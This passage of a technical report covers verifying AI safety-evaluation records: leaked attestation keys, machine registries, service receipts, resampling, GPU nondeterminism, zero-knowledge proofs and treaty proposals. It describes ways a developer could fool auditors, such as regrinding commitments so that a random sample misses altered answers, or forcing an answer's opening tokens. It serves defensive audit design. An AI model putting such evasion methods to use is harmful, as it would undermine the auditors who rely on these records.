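Logging does not correct a record that was already false when it was logged. If the developer used Mior in September and logged the result the same day, the log would preserve a forged record with an accurate date. It would also preserve the quote for later investigation, and the developer's signature would still link the developer to the claim.

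Revocation may also affect honest records. When a vendor discovers a leaked key, it normally revokes the certificate, and a verifier rerunning the checks will then reject every quote under that certificate. The auditor should not use the old verification result to dismiss the revocation. The auditor needs to know whether anyone outside the chip could have had the key when the quote first appeared in the log, but often nobody can establish when the key leaked.

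A disclosure weakens a record without necessarily making it worthless. As an illustration, suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model would produce a passing record 95% of the time. Before the disclosure, the auditor thought an unsafe model had a 1% chance of producing one, through luck or forgery. After a passing record, the probability that the model is unsafe would be

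(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

If the disclosure raised the 1% to 30%, the same calculation would give about 7%. This is below the auditor's initial 20%, so the passing record would still be evidence of safety, but the remaining risk would be almost 28 times as high as with the 1%. The 30% depends on the developer's motives and opportunities as well as on the flaw, so the auditor cannot determine it from the quote.

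For a 20-minute evaluation, the simplest response is to repeat the run. The auditor should write new prompts and check that the weights have the same hash. If the weakness is physical, repeating the run on the developer's server would leave the same doubt, so the auditor should ask for a machine in someone else's custody. A training run that took months is much harder to repeat, and its old quotes may be the only attestation evidence that remains.

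## Checks that do not depend on the operator's keys

A developer who has extracted an attestation key can produce a quote that passes every check, so the auditor also needs evidence that the developer cannot forge with that key. This evidence could come from whoever guards the machine, from outside services the model used, or from repeating part of the computation.

| Check | False record it can expose | Main cost | Whom the auditor trusts instead |
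|---|---|---|---|
| Custody by an independent host | A quote from a machine the developer could attack | Moving the weights to another building | The host |
| Receipts from outside services | An agent's log with missing or altered actions | Persuading services to sign | The services |
| Recomputing a sample | Altered answers or a different model | Access to the weights, and some GPU time | Whoever runs the second computation |
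| Cryptographic proof | Altered answers or a different model | Hours or days of extra computing | The proof system and its software |

None of these checks shows how many runs the developer left out, so the auditor still needs registration and run numbers.

### Lists of approved machines

The auditor could keep a list of approved machines and reject quotes from all others. Several blockchain networks adopted this kind of control after the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. According to Ritual's essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

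With a list of machines, an auditor can rule out a quote signed with a key from a second server, but they also need to know who has the listed machine. Google now publishes a registry of the machines that host its TDX VMs. Flashbots, an Ethereum software company, has added the registry to its verification library, which reads the platform identifier from the certificate and looks it up with a single request. This fills the gap in Google's TDX attestation described earlier, but only for Google's machines.

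Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. The verifier would check an identifier in the quote against that statement. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. The Ritual essay reported that Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and that AMD had announced no equivalent.

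*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term Proof of Cloud for any cryptographic proof that a confidential VM runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. It compares Intel's scheme with Data Center Execution Assurance, a design proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025). That design combines the chip maker's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the infrastructure owner vouches for. The verifier checks that measurements from the two sources match, and a time limit on replies makes it harder to relay the challenge to a distant machine. The design also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's does not, but it is harder to integrate. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach both work at Flashbots, which developed Data Center Execution Assurance.

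They acknowledge that both schemes describe a machine's custody only at one point in time. A dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed server from the building, and it would still pass the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses the same name for a shared registry. zkVerify (2025), an alliance member, describes the registry as a public, append-only list that links hardware identifiers to verified locations. The alliance plans three levels of checking, but the Ritual essay found only the lowest in use. At that level, people confirm that a provider controls each processor. The registry also had no public search interface. Checking processors individually would be slow for a large data centre but manageable for the single server in the invented run.

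A verifier can also check a machine's location remotely by timing its reply to a challenge. Nothing travels faster than light, so a machine that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Brass and Aarne, who estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Timing could help find smuggled chips, but it cannot distinguish the developer's building from the one next door. Another machine with a copy of the key could also answer from somewhere else.

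### Independent hosts, inspections and seals

The auditor and the developer could agree to run the evaluation on an independent company's server. The developer would send the 140 gigabytes of weights encrypted, and a confidential VM would decrypt them after attestation. The auditor would have to trust that the host had not colluded with the developer. The developer would take on the risk that the host might use its physical access to extract the weights.

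If the developer refused to let the weights leave its building, the auditor could attend the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Watching the server for 20 minutes would not reveal that someone had extracted its key months earlier.

The auditor could instead buy a server, seal its case and deliver it to the developer. An intact seal would be evidence that nobody had attached a device to the memory. The auditor would have to inspect the seal after the run and attend any repair that required opening the case. For an existing server, the auditor could supervise a factory reset before sealing the case, which would at least invalidate endorsements of the server's old identity.

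Some researchers propose hardware that responds to tampering. In one design by Petrie and colleagues, a separate processor monitors the AI chip from inside a protective enclosure. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. The designers expect reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

### Receipts from the services an agent uses

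Some evaluations test an AI agent that acts through outside services, for example by sending emails or editing a database. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that these services sign receipts for what the agent did. The design, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the public key of the person entitled to read the receipts. The token issuer's signature prevents the operator from substituting another key.
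2. The service checks the token, handles the request, and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and response.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the reader's public key, signs it with its own private key, and publishes it in a public log.
4. The reader finds the receipts by a hash of the token and decrypts them.

Figuera claims that neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, even with full control of the agent's software. The claim depends on the services' signing keys being safe and at least one service being honest. Many existing products lack this protection because the operator, or software it runs, signs the receipts.

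Suppose the developer's log shows 12 emails, but an email service has published 40 receipts. The auditor can hash the 12 logged emails and find that 28 receipts have no match. The developer could not remove those receipts, because it does not control the service or the log where the receipts are published.

Missing receipts are harder to interpret, because an agent that avoids participating services leaves none. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign false receipts. Figuera concedes that services currently have no incentive to take part. In a safety test, the auditor could avoid relying on an outside provider by running the email service itself. But the receipts would not show which model sent the emails, so the developer could give the token to a safer model. In the invented run, the model only answers prompts, so there would be no outside service to sign receipts.

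### Recomputing a sample

The auditor could have someone else run part of the evaluation again. If the developer altered 10 of the 1,000 answers and the auditor chose 300 at random, the probability of including at least one altered answer would be

1 − C(990, 300) / C(1000, 300) ≈ 97%

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all 300 answers come from the 990 genuine ones.

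| Answers altered | Chance of including one in a sample of 100 | Chance of including one in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 28 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

The developer in the earlier forgery replaced 28 answers, so even a sample of 100 would probably include one.

The auditor must choose the sample after the developer has committed to the answers, using a random value the developer cannot predict. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a system in which the sample depended only on the prover's own commitment. A dishonest prover could keep changing the commitment until the sample missed the false part, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small language model. If the sample in the invented run depended only on the root of the results tree, the developer could change one salt to get a new root and so a new sample. With 10 altered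 answers and a sample of 300, it would need about 36 attempts on average to get a sample that missed all 10.

Whoever repeats the prompts also needs the weights, which the auditor does not have. The developer could send the weights to an independent host, which would check their hash before running the sample. With several hosts, cheating would be harder to hide, because one honest host could report a discrepancy. But, as the Ritual essay notes, each extra host with the secret is another place it could leak from.

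Repeating 300 answers at the original speed would take six minutes. The host could go faster because it already has the answers and can process all the tokens in each one at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical speed-up of three to five times for this kind of processing, which would cut the time to between one and two minutes.

### Rounding differences between GPUs

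Even without tampering, a second run may produce different text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

GPUs may change the order of their calculations depending on how many requests they are processing. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size as causes of different outputs, even with identical weights, prompts and software versions. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, although the model always chose its most likely token.

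One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, so the auditor cannot simply compare the two texts. Karvonen and colleagues instead run the model over the claimed answer and check each token separately. When a model samples text, it gives each possible token a score, adds random noise generated from a seed, and chooses the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can calculate

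d = highest total − total of the claimed token

If the verifier would have chosen the same token, d is zero. If the two best tokens have totals of 14.20 and 14.19, rounding might swap their order and make d 0.01. A claimed token with a total of 9 would make d 5.2, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier sets its tolerance by measuring d in honest runs.

In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter from the original within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from different types of GPU, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature on the 30-billion-parameter model. It could detect the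 change when the hardware and software matched, so the auditor should require the same GPU model and software for both runs.

These tests averaged d over many tokens, which suits changes that affect the whole output. A forger could instead force only the start of an answer, such as "Sorry", and let the real model continue with the correct seed, so that nearly all the later tokens matched. The auditor should therefore also examine the largest d in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large differences helped detect a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens.

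In tests, fingerprints of the model's internal calculations revealed 4-bit compression within two tokens. The fingerprints would not reveal altered answers, because the developer could write any answer, run the real model over it, and submit the correct fingerprint.

Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that compares repeated runs for exact equality, which works only if every bit is reproducible. Software can achieve this on identical hardware by fixing the order of addition, an approach adopted by the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a fixed order prevents GPUs from using their full parallelism. Its alternative generates tokens at normal speed, then checks them and redoes any that do not match. The ReproFuse software in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU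 Architectures* gave identical results on three types of GPU, but this was reported only for the model's linear layers. For a 20-minute evaluation, the auditor could accept the slower fixed-order mode and use the same type of server for both runs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check the answers without the developer revealing the weights. The developer commits to the weights and produces a mathematical proof that the model with those weights gave these answers to these prompts. The proof doesn't rely on a TEE or attestation key, so physical control of the server does not help the developer forge it. The auditor has to trust the proof system and its software. Some systems also need public parameters from a trustworthy source, because whoever generates them may learn a secret that can be used to forge proofs.

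The main obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The paper's own protocol is much faster. It commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along one path through the model, but the proof includes some of the weights.

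Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, which gives 803 seconds to prove about 2,000 tokens together. The 18-day estimate is therefore probably far too high for an answer that already exists.

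*Sable* reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model. The figure is low partly because the system ran on a faster GPU. If each prompt and its answer totaled 500 tokens, the invented run would have 500,000 tokens. Proving the whole run for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about five to seven hours on one such GPU, assuming *Sable*'s rate still applied at that size. At zkLLM's rate, it would take 12 days. Proving a random sample of 300 answers would cut either time by 70%.

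*Sable*'s proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they might reveal information about the weights. It cites FlashProve, whose proofs are zero-knowledge and take 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, but that figure is for a different kind of model and only 1,024 tokens of context. Proving on ordinary processors is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. At that rate, 500,000 tokens would take about six days.

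Lim and Yong handled a model the size of the invented one by proving only part of the calculation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved five in 1,259 seconds. The run had a maximum context of eight tokens and took over 13 hours, mostly because the system ran the model in slow integer arithmetic. If one of the 161 parts subject to random selection was false, the sample had only a 3 in 161 chance of including it, or about 1.9%. Their proofs do not hide the weights either.

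Because the proof uses integer arithmetic, it also applies to a modified model rather than the original. Lim and Yong found that, for a smaller model, the two versions had the same most likely token at about 85% of positions. A proof about the modified version would not establish the original's safety score, so the developer would have to release the modified version.

Training is harder to prove because it involves far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. A large training run uses trillions of tokens, so at these speeds a verifier could only spot-check it.

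### Proposals for regulation and treaties

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that this rule, the US reporting requirement revoked in January 2025, and the UK's voluntary scheme all lacked an independent technical way to verify how much computing companies report. A TEE could in principle sign evidence that a training run stayed below the threshold, left out a prohibited dataset, or passed a particular safety test.

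Treaty proposals usually combine attestation with other checks. Belfield proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ramiah and colleagues propose chip registries and hardware limits on computation. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would regularly save copies of a model's weights during training and record their hashes. Inspectors would examine the logs from a sample of chips, and both sides could check those logs on a computer cluster they both trust. This would make it harder to pass off a false record with one stolen key, because the saved weights would also have to be consistent with the declared training.

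*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the main mechanisms as follows:

| Mechanism | Feasibility in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Chip registries and software location checks | Near-term |
| Remote attestation on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| TEE attestation of AI workloads for governance | Requires research and development |
| Remote attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
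| Proof of training | Requires research and development |
| Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |

A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires research and development" is plausible but has no working prototype. The "requires research and development" rating is too pessimistic for a small evaluation, since Schnabl's and Chantasantitam's teams have built prototypes. It is more reasonable for a large training run by an operator who might attack the hardware.

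The paper also assumes that commercial companies would mostly attack software and firmware, and that physical attacks are realistic only for better-resourced groups. Memory attacks costing less than $1,000 make this doubtful. For states, the paper recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, similar to the seals and inspections used for nuclear material. A device attached to the memory for 15 minutes might leave no mark on the chip, so inspectors would also need a seal on the server's case.
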